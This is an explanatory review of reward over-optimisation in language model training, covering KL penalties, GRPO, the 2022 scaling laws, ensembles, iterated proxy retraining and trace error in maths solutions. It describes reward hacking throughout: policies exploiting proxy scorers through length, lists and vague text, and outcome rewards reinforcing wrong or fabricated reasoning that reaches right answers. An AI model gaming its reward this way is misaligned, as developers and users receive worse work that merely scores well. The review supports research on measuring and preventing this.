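# Over-optimisation against outcome and process reward models

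## How reward models train language models

Over-optimisation means training a model against a score beyond the point where a higher score still brings better results. It arises in language models because developers can rarely compute what they want from a response, such as a sound proof, a useful summary or a program that works on every input. They train instead on something easier to measure, such as whether the final answer matches an answer key or the score that a second model assigns to the text. This substitute is the proxy reward, and what the developers want is the true reward. An outcome reward is a proxy that depends only on the result of a response, while a process reward scores the steps that lead to the result.

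According to Goodhart's law, a proxy stops being a good measure once it becomes the target. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain how this happens in training. Early on, responses with a high proxy reward tend to be better. Strong optimisation then moves the model towards unusual responses that barely appeared in the data used to build the proxy, and superficial marks of quality (length, a confident tone, tidy formatting) can dominate their scores. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

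### The policy and its objective

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each time, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the prompt and the text so far. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, written π(a | s), where the state s is the text so far and the action a is what comes next. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling of Search and Learning* that an action can be a single token, a reasoning step or an entire solution.

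In each round of training, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, a program or another model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The next round uses new responses from the updated policy. The policy learns from these scores, so nobody has to write example answers for it to copy.

Training starts from a model that already writes fluently, and developers usually keep a frozen earlier version as the reference policy, π_ref. It appears in the standard objective, set out by Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which in terms of prompts x and responses y is:

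$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's responses over the training prompts 𝒟. The right-hand term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy. KL divergence measures that movement as the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own responses. If the policy picks a token to which it gives probability 0.8 and the reference policy gives 0.2, that token adds log 4, about 1.39, to this difference. A token to which both policies give the same probability adds nothing. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of KL divergence. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, uses β = 0.04,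 at which the token in this example would add about 0.055 units of reward to the penalty.

A large β keeps the policy close to where it started, and a small β leaves it freer to optimise for reward. *DeepSeekMath* describes this kind of KL penalty as the standard protection against over-optimising a reward model. The penalty is steepest where the policy puts a lot of probability on text that the reference policy would almost never write, whether that text is gibberish that happens to score well or a brilliant proof. Because the penalty doesn't measure quality, it can slow reward hacking only by slowing every other change to the policy too.

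Best-of-N sampling also optimises against a reward, but without training the model. The model writes N responses to a prompt and the user keeps the one with the highest score. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses this as a standard comparison. If the model solves a problem with probability p and the scores are always right, best-of-N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a model that solves a problem one time in five succeeds about 83 per cent of the time with eight tries. If the scores are sometimes wrong, a larger N also gives more chances to draw a response that is scored too highly. The selected responses follow a different distribution from the model's ordinary ones, and Lambert notes that researchers can measure the KL divergence between the two. They can use the same measure to compare best-of-N with reinforcement learning. As the divergence grows,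 true reward can rise for a while and then fall.

### Four sources of a score

The reward r in the objective can come from a program or a trained model, and it can be assigned to a whole response or to each step. Discussions of "process versus outcome" often conflate these two distinctions, but the four combinations fail in different ways.

A verifiable outcome reward comes from a program that compares the final answer with a known one, or runs submitted code against a set of tests, and returns 1 or 0. The program has no learned parts and always gives the same answer the same score. However, a test suite covers only some inputs, and comparing final answers ignores the working. Wang and colleagues observe that a careful derivation and a lucky guess with invented working get the same reward.

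An outcome reward model (ORM) is a learned substitute for such a program. In the recipe Lambert describes, developers collect responses, mark each one correct or incorrect, copy that mark onto every token of the response, and train a model to predict it. The model then estimates the probability that a response ends in a right answer. If a training solution reached the right answer through a mistake, the tokens of the mistake are also labelled correct. Lambert reserves the term ORM for models trained on such labels, while Zeng and colleagues also count models trained on people's choices between two responses as a source of outcome rewards. The wider sense is more useful for discussing over-optimisation, because both kinds of model learn from judgements of whole responses.

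A process reward model, or PRM, is a learned model that scores each step of a solution. Typically, the labels are 1 for a correct step, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for an incorrect one, and the model learns to predict the label at the end of each step. Human annotation is expensive, so many developers generate the labels automatically.

Finally, an exact step checker is a program that uses fixed rules to decide whether each step is valid. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) mentions two tools that can do this: Isabelle, which checks mathematical proofs, and Z3, which decides whether logical formulas can be true. The FOVER project uses such tools to label steps as training data for PRMs. The labels are then accurate, but the PRM trained on them is still a learned model and can make mistakes. An exact checker also needs steps in a formal language, or at least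 in a form that fixed rules can decide, so it can't check most of what people ask language models to write.

The ORM and the PRM are learned, and the other two are not. Zeng and colleagues explain why this matters when a policy is trained against them. A reward model learns from responses that an earlier policy wrote. As training changes the policy, its responses look less like those examples, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Larger reward models and more data reduce the problem but don't remove it. The more direct remedy is to keep retraining the reward model on the new policy's responses, as *DeepSeekMath* does in one set of experiments, mixing in 10 per cent of older data.

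A general-purpose language model prompted to act as a judge also belongs with the learned scorers. Wang and colleagues argue that the reward carries over the judge's biases, which the policy can learn to exploit. Zeng and colleagues take the opposite view, that such a judge is not subject to the problem because it does not depend on the policy. This is hard to accept, because the blind spots of a fixed judge stay the same throughout training, and the policy gets as many attempts as it needs to find them.

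### What a step score can mean

An outcome score in mathematics indicates whether the answer is right, but a step score has no such obvious meaning, and researchers use at least three different definitions.

One kind of label records whether a step is valid. Human annotators usually assign it, and Lambert cautions that it does not necessarily show whether the solution is on the right path.

Another is the chance of success from here. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of step t as

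$$q_t = \Pr(\text{final answer is correct} \mid x,\, s_{\le t})$$

where x is the problem and s_{≤t} are the steps up to and including step t. Developers can estimate this without any human labels. They have a model finish the solution many times from that point and count how often it gets the right answer.

The remaining meaning is progress, which is how much the step changed that chance, q_t − q_{t−1}. Setlur and colleagues argue that a process reward should measure progress.

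The three can part company on very simple problems. Take 19 × 21, and imagine a policy that gets it right in 60 per cent of attempts. It writes the four steps below. (The chances are invented for the example.)

| Step | Correct? | Chance of a right final answer after the step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 × 21 is 19 × 20 plus one more 19. | Yes | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| To get 19 × 20, add twenty 19s one at a time. | Yes | 0.70 | −0.20 |
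| Quicker: 20 × 20 = 400, and 400 − 10 = 380. | No | 0.95 | +0.25 |
| 380 + 19 = 399. | Yes | 1.00 | +0.05 |

The plan to add twenty 19s is valid arithmetic, and success is still likely after it, but it lowered the chance of success because each addition could go wrong. The next line contains the false equation 400 − 10 = 380, where the policy should have subtracted 20. Because 380 is the right value for 19 × 20, both the chance of success and the progress score are still high. A correctness label would penalise this line, but an outcome reward would give the whole solution full marks.

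Setlur and colleagues give an example in which a search keeps different steps depending on whether it ranks them by the chance of success or by progress, meaning the change in that chance. The search keeps only the two most promising partial solutions at each stage. One candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong position, while another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker one. Ranking by the chance of success keeps the harmful step and discards the useful one. They propose adding the two quantities, with a weight on progress.

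Both quantities also depend on which model finishes the solution. A very strong model can recover from almost any step and a very weak one fails from everywhere, so in either case every change in the chance of success comes out near zero. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a different policy from the one in training, chosen to be neither too strong nor too weak. Using another policy's estimates can harm training, however, as it did in an experiment by Xiong and others that Zeng and colleagues cite. That experiment concerned the chance of success, not the change in it, so the two findings do not strictly conflict. They do show that a step score of this kind, unlike the step's correctness, depends on the model that finishes the solution as well as on the step.

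### Advantages, GRPO and the vanishing signal

A raw reward is a poor guide to how much a policy should change. A reward of 1 provides no new information on a problem that the policy always solves, but a good deal on one that it solves one time in ten. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is how much better an action did than the policy's average action in the same situation. The progress score is the advantage of a single step when the policy itself completes the rest of the solution.

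The average has to come from somewhere. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm, estimates it with a second network that is typically about as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each with the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

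Suppose the policy writes four responses to 19 × 21 and only one ends in 399. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The standard deviation is 0.433 if the sum of squared deviations is divided by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. The right response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Some versions divide the sum by three, which gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. The update then makes the right response more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

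Every token in a response receives the same advantage. If the right response was the four-step solution in the table, training reinforces the false equation as much as the good opening step. Outcome rewards do not solve the problem of credit assignment, which is deciding how much each step contributed to the result.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a process version of GRPO, which normalises all the step scores in the group and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. If a response has three steps with normalised scores of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, the tokens in those steps get advantages of 0, −0.5 and −1 respectively, so training discourages the bad step most.

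Suppose all four responses end in 399. The mean is 1, and every difference from the mean is 0, as is the standard deviation, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Implementations then set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, and the same thing happens when all four are wrong. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes no gradient, leaving only the KL penalty, if there is one.

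This is common. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of N responses contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N − p^N, a formula from *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For groups of four, this is 88 per cent at p = 0.5, 34 per cent at p = 0.9 and 4 per cent at p = 0.99. Larger groups are mixed more often. With 64 responses per problem, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*, a policy that is right 99 per cent of the time produces a mixed group 47 per cent of the time. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows, for a simplified form of GRPO, that the gradient is largest when half the group succeeds.

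A prompt therefore stops providing a training signal once the policy answers it correctly every time. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, found that the number of prompts whose sampled answers were all correct kept growing during training. The system samples extra prompts and discards those that the policy gets entirely right or entirely wrong. This makes better use of each batch, but the policy still learns nothing from the discarded prompts. If all four answers to a prompt are right, but one came from sound reasoning and three from guesses, an outcome reward scores them equally, so training does not favour the sound one.

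Step scores can break the tie, which is a large part of their appeal. But when every answer in a group is correct, the update depends only on the differences between step scores, so the policy learns any quirk of the PRM that those differences reflect.

### The belief about robustness

The common view is, roughly, that outcome signals are easy to produce but encourage shortcuts, while process signals are robust but harder to produce. Both parts of this view have reasonable support. Zeng and colleagues call outcome rewards relatively easy to construct and warn that they may lead a model to produce incorrect steps. Wang and colleagues also list guessing and fabricated reasoning as shortcuts. Zheng and colleagues list improved robustness and finer credit assignment as benefits of process reward models.

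Many people in the field would disagree that process rewards are harder to hack than outcome rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes process rewards as harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier to hack. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining the two kinds of reward, nearly reverses the common view. It says that outcome rewards are difficult to hack when the verifier is trustworthy, and that process reward models are open to hacking because they are learned.

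Part of this dispute comes from comparing different things. *VeriGate* compares a program that checks results with a learned model that scores steps, so the gap could come from either scoring steps or using a learned scorer. It would be fairer to compare a learned outcome reward model with a learned process reward model, or a process reward model with an exact checker of the same steps.

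## An outcome reward model pushed too far: OpenAI's 2022 measurements

Researchers had reported over-optimisation of language models before 2022, but mostly as anecdotes. Measuring it properly requires many judgements of true reward throughout optimisation, and human judges are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a large reward model as the judge. Several later teams copied the design.

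### A reward model as the judge

The judge was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Its score counted as the true reward by definition. A policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the team labelled the response with the higher judge score as the better one. The team made 100,000 of these comparisons and kept a tenth for testing. They used the rest to train proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which response had the higher judge score. Each proxy gives one score to a whole response, so it is an outcome reward model in the wider sense.

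They then optimised policies against the proxies, using best-of-N and PPO, and had the judge score the responses. Neither method used these scores, so the team could see where proxy reward and true reward diverged.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's top choice from ten responses was "A sponge". From 100, it was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the judge at −0.34. From 30,000, it was a response about a pothole. The judge gave that 0.55, slightly more than the 0.48 it gave the sponge, so the judge's scores can be odd too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture this kind of error, where the judge's scores differ from what people want.

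### The two fitted laws

Single prompts jump around like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. They found that true reward follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

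where R is the gain over the starting policy. The constants α and β come from fitting the curves to data, and they differ between methods and between proxies. (This β is not the KL coefficient in the training objective.)

In the best-of-N law, αd is a gain that grows steadily and βd² is a loss that starts small and catches up. The slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β), so true reward peaks there, at a height of α²/(4β). The gain has gone at d = α/β, twice as far out. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is also a simple function of the number of samples, log N − (N − 1)/N. Taking α = 1 and β = 0.2 for illustration gives:

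| d | KL divergence | Samples needed | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | 0 |

With these values, drawing more than 1,400 samples costs more and gives worse responses. But losing the entire gain would take 200 billion samples, so the cost of sampling limits the damage. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. The team found that without a KL penalty, the policy's KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

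The reinforcement learning law peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its gain falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues note that the law can't hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope becomes infinite there.

The best evidence for the best-of-N law is that it predicted new data, since a formula with two adjustable constants can fit many curves. The team settled on the formula using data up to N = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6. They then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10, and the formula still fit. They also checked that the reinforcement learning law extrapolates from low to high KL divergence, but the best-of-N formula was the only one they chose before collecting the data to test it.

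### What moved the peak

Larger proxies were harder to over-optimise. As the proxy grew, β fell smoothly under both methods, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed, so true reward peaked later and higher.

More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating old ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered it only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. However, the team found no clean formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

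A policy with 6 billion parameters started from better responses than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but the true reward of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy reward and true reward was also almost the same for both. This surprised the team, since one might expect a larger policy to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. The result is only partly reassuring, because they tested just two sizes, both from the GPT-3 family. They warn that the laws may break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

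KL divergence was a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-N to reach the same true reward, so a safe stopping point for one method is little guide to a safe stopping point for the other. The two methods look much more alike when true reward is plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true reward.

### Why noise alone does not explain the fall

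The simplest model of an imperfect proxy is the truth plus random noise. Call the true reward X and the noise Z, and suppose they are independent. Selecting responses with a high X + Z selects partly for good responses and partly for lucky ones. This effect goes by the name of regressional Goodhart. If X and Z both follow normal distributions, a response with proxy score c has an expected true reward of

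$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=c] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(c-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

This follows because X and X + Z are jointly normal, which makes the best estimate of X from X + Z a straight line. The slope of that line is the covariance of X and X + Z divided by the variance of X + Z. The covariance is Var(X) because the noise Z is independent of X.

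Suppose both averages are zero and the noise varies as much as the true reward. The fraction is then one half, so a response with a proxy score of 4 has an expected true reward of 2, and one with a score of 6 has an expected true reward of 3. A higher score still means a better response, even though the expected true reward is only half the score. More noise flattens the line but never makes it slope downwards. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured do turn downwards, so something other than this noise must be causing the decline.

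"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of the fall in true reward to the proxy's errors on unfamiliar responses, an effect called extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, it keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping. On this reading, noise explains why true reward rises more slowly than proxy reward from the start, and errors on unfamiliar responses account for most of the β term.

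Noise with a different distribution could also make true reward fall. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. If we select only responses above a threshold proxy score and keep raising the threshold, eventually nearly every response that passes does so because of an extreme error, and average true reward returns to its starting value. It can't go lower, because a better response is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one. Both fitted laws eventually go below the starting value, which requires errors that favour bad responses, such as scoring padded responses too highly. Kwa and colleagues also found that the scores of two open reward models mostly looked light-tailed, which makes heavy-tailed errors a less likely explanation for language models.

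### What a KL penalty can do

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty and found that it did not change the true reward at a given distance from the initial policy. A policy trained with a penalty stopped moving sooner, so the penalty worked like early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and true reward. The team cautions that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

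In theory, a weak KL penalty can greatly amplify a proxy's errors. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) start from the known result that the policy maximising the objective multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by e^(r/λ), where r is the proxy's score and λ is the KL coefficient, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If two responses are equally good but the proxy scores one of them 0.5 too high, optimisation at λ = 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the overrated response by e⁵, or about 150. At 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the factor is about 270,000. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss from training on the proxy grows exponentially with both the size of the proxy's errors and 1/λ.

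In experiments on a safety task and a summarisation task, PPO, GRPO and DPO (a method that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses) stayed well below the highest reward possible for their KL divergence. Best-of-N came close to that maximum, which is consistent with the 2022 finding that reinforcement learning uses KL divergence inefficiently.

A KL penalty may not help at all when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. For example, the reference policy might write a worthless response once in a million attempts, and the proxy might give that response a score of one million. A policy that writes it once in a thousand attempts raises the average score by about 1,000, while its KL divergence from the reference policy is less than 0.01. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily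 close to the reference policy. This can't happen with a bounded reward, such as a verifiable reward of 0 or 1, though such a reward can still score responses incorrectly.

### How much optimisation the data can support

If a KL penalty mostly decides when to stop, developers need to know where the stopping point should be. It ought to depend on how much data went into the proxy, which is the relationship that the 2022 experiments left unclear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a formula for it. With M comparisons to train the proxy and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

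$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The model assumes a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the pool is relevant. The developer sees M comparisons between pairs of responses from the pool and must then pick a good response to a new prompt.

The gain can be no larger than the smaller of two limits. The first depends on K and holds however much data there is. By a standard inequality, a policy within KL divergence K of a policy that is independent of the rewards can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and the best choice of t makes this σ√(2K). The second limit comes from the number of comparisons, M, and holds even without a KL limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data contain no information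 about the rest. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of 2pM random draws, which has an expected value of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

To show that a policy can get near the limit, they use all M comparisons to compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses. This ranks the whole set, and the policy picks the highest-ranked response relevant to the prompt, as far as its KL limit allows. Since log √M is half of log M, the two bounds differ by a factor of about √2 when M and K are large.

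The practical advice is to set K near log(pM), because a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Since the target is logarithmic, ten times as much data raises it by only about 2.3 units of KL divergence. The upper limit on the reward gain also rises slowly. With σ = 1 and p = 0.01, it is about 4.2 for 300,000 comparisons and about 4.7 for three million. Nobody can measure p directly, so the rule is more useful for adjusting K as data grows than for choosing its value in a particular project.

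A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true reward, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The team trained proxies on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and recorded the highest true reward they could reach on 128 new prompts by optimising against each one. They optimised with best-of-N, using up to 8,192 samples, and with a reweighting of the same samples that imitates ideal reinforcement learning. For the smallest proxy and best-of-N, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak true reward, against 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M.

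But log M, without the square root, explained 99.0 per cent. The two functions have nearly the same shape over this range, and the results for the smallest proxy don't distinguish between them. With clean labels, the square root fits the larger proxies better. When the team added noise to the judge's choices, changing about a third of the labels, the fit dropped to around 95 or 96 per cent, and plain log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The finding that reward grows very slowly with data looks solid, but the exact formula is less certain. The team didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning or ask people for their preferences.

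The theory also does not account for the fall in true reward, because it assumes a better proxy than those used in practice. Its proxy is the best possible estimate of true reward given the data, so optimising it harder never lowers true reward on average, and the gain levels off.

### Ensembles of reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, a policy that has to satisfy several of them has fewer mistakes to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with groups of five proxies trained on the same data from different random starting points. They combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

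Suppose that four of the proxies give a worthless response 0 and the fifth gives it 5. The mean score is 1, so using the mean still rewards the policy for producing the response. Using the lowest score gives 0. The variance of the five scores is 4, and subtracting half of it from the mean gives −1, which trains the policy to avoid the response.

A 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the true reward and the labels in this experiment, and the team flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-N and up to 12,500 samples, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement produced no over-optimisation, while using the mean still did when labels were noisy. Final true reward was about 30 per cent higher than with a single proxy when labels were clean, and about 75 per cent higher when they were noisy. With PPO, ensembles reduced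 over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough and did not visibly reduce true reward. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced true reward considerably.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They used real human preferences and trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, from five separate pretraining runs. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best, which is the kind of diversity an ensemble needs. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-N with an average single model beat the starting policy on 85.3 per cent of prompts. An ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run did so on 87.3 per cent, and one with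 members from separate runs on 90 per cent.

All members of an ensemble shared some errors. When the team trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about half, compared with 8 per cent in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length, while models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries that left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Ensembles prevented none of this, because all the members gave these outputs high scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the theoretical reason, which is that averaging removes independent errors with no consistent direction but leaves shared ones. Tests at Berkeley in 2026 found a similar weakness for style in process reward models.

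Both studies found that ensembles help and that PPO can still over-optimise them, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. But Coste and colleagues used labels from a reward model, and human preferences may well contain more of the shallow patterns that every proxy learns. The more cautious conclusion is therefore the better guide for anyone training on human data.

### Retraining the proxy as the policy changes

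The other remedy is to keep the proxy up to date. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement learning law would imply if developers split training into k rounds and trained a new proxy for each. If every round covers a distance of d/k and the constants stay the same, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

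The last term is the benefit of retraining. It grows with log k, so going from one round to two helps more than going from two to three, and so on.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models and again found diminishing returns. In the first round, true reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained. The two choices that worked best were training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from its original version each time. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation. This is a problem for the formula above, which assumes that the policy carries on and that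 the distances add up.

Collecting new comparisons for every round costs money. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead update part of the reward model at every training step, without new labels. Their reward model also takes the policy's internal activations as input, and it is trained on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group. With GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, rose from 32.6 to 39.4 per cent. In a run with a similar algorithm, the reward model's accuracy on human preferences rose from 72.3 to 78.6 per cent. These are large gains for little extra computation. However, the training pairs are based on the reward model's own scores, so if it consistently scores a bad habit highly, the updates contain nothing to correct the error.

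Retraining the proxy can also make things worse. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) note that the policy's responses become the next proxy's training data, but standard algorithms treat the proxy as fixed. They show mathematically that the policy's full gradient has an extra term for each response's effect on the retrained proxy. Without that term, the policy can fill the training data with responses that exploit the proxy's errors, and retraining then reinforces those errors. In small experiments, this was most likely when the proxy was too simple to represent the true reward. Their remedy is to penalise responses according to how they would shift the proxy, which produced better responses than ordinary retraining on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Collapse is not inevitable, since Wolf and colleagues saw steady improvement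 even with proxies as small as a hundredth of the judge's size. Pooling the data from every round may have helped, since it keeps the earlier, more varied responses in the training set.

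## Right answers from wrong reasoning: outcome rewards in mathematics

School mathematics problems have an answer key, unlike the open-ended requests that Gao and colleagues worked with. A program that compares a final number with the key makes hardly any mistakes for a policy to exploit, but it accepts a wrong argument that ends in the right number. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often that happens in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, the first full comparison of the two kinds of feedback on problems written in ordinary language.

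### Choosing which solutions to imitate

The DeepMind team used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers. The few-shot version of the model had five worked examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned version was trained to copy human-written solutions to about 7,000 problems, which the team counts as process feedback because the model copies every step.

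They then trained both versions by expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at each problem, a selection rule picks some of them, and the model learns to imitate the ones picked. The improved model then writes new attempts, and so on for five rounds. The team compared three selection rules:

- Final-answer training generates 96 solutions and selects from those with the right answer.
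- ORM training generates 96 solutions and keeps the one that an outcome reward model scores highest.
- PRM training generates 96 candidates for the next step, keeps the one that a process reward model scores highest, and carries on from there until the solution is complete.

The model again wrote 96 solutions to each test problem. Without a reward model, the team took the most common answer. With one, they added up the scores of the solutions that reached each answer and took the answer with the highest total.

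### Trace error

Trace error is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. It excludes solutions with wrong final answers because an answer key is enough to filter those out, but an answer key can't detect a flawed solution that reaches the right answer.

One problem in the paper asks how much water a boat takes in over 80 feet if it takes in 0.2 litres for every foot rowed. The model multiplied 80 by 0.02, stated that the boat had taken in 1.6 litres, and then gave 16 as its final answer. The correct answer is 16, so a check of the final answer gives the solution full marks.

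To find such cases, annotators read the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, then marked the first step with a major mistake. The instructions defined a major mistake as a step that contained incorrect information or would have to be undone to reach the correct solution. Steps before the mark counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect. Annotating 1,560 solutions this way produced 9,856 step labels for training the PRM, a small set by later standards. To measure trace error, annotators read each model's solutions to 200 problems, with two people judging each solution.

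Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the qualifying test for this work, and those who passed still found the work hard. When a solution had the right answer, two annotators agreed 87 per cent of the time about whether the whole solution was sound, but they would have agreed about 80 per cent of the time by chance because most of the solutions were sound. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.34. The paper prints five randomly chosen trace errors, and the team disagrees with the annotator about one of them, a solution marked wrong because of a blank line.

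### What the comparison found

The results below include a range for each trace error. The low figure counts only solutions that both annotators considered flawed, and the high figure counts solutions that at least one of them considered flawed.

| Start | Selection rule in training | Choice of test answer | Wrong final answers | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | Final answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
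| Fine-tuned | None | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Few-shot | Final answer | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Few-shot | ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Fine-tuned | Final answer | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Fine-tuned | ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Fine-tuned | PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Outcome feedback did nearly as well as process feedback on final answers, with far less labelling. Without reward models, the few-shot model trained on final answers got 23.5 per cent of them wrong, against 22.3 per cent for the model trained to copy human solutions. Training on final answers required only one to four tokens of labelling per problem, compared with several hundred for a full solution.

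Trace error looks very different. The best few-shot model trained on final answers had a trace error of 12.4 per cent, against 5.5 per cent with ORM training and 3.8 per cent with PRM training. These are the figures usually quoted, but they include flaws that only one of the two annotators saw. If we count only the flaws that both saw, the few-shot model trained on final answers has a lower trace error than the one trained with the ORM, at 2.1 against 2.6 per cent, a difference of about one solution in the 200 checked for each model. The whole gap between 12.4 and 5.5 per cent therefore comes from solutions on which the annotators disagreed. The gap may still be real. Final-answer training produced sentences like "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day", and annotators could reasonably disagree about whether such a sentence is wrong or just badly put.

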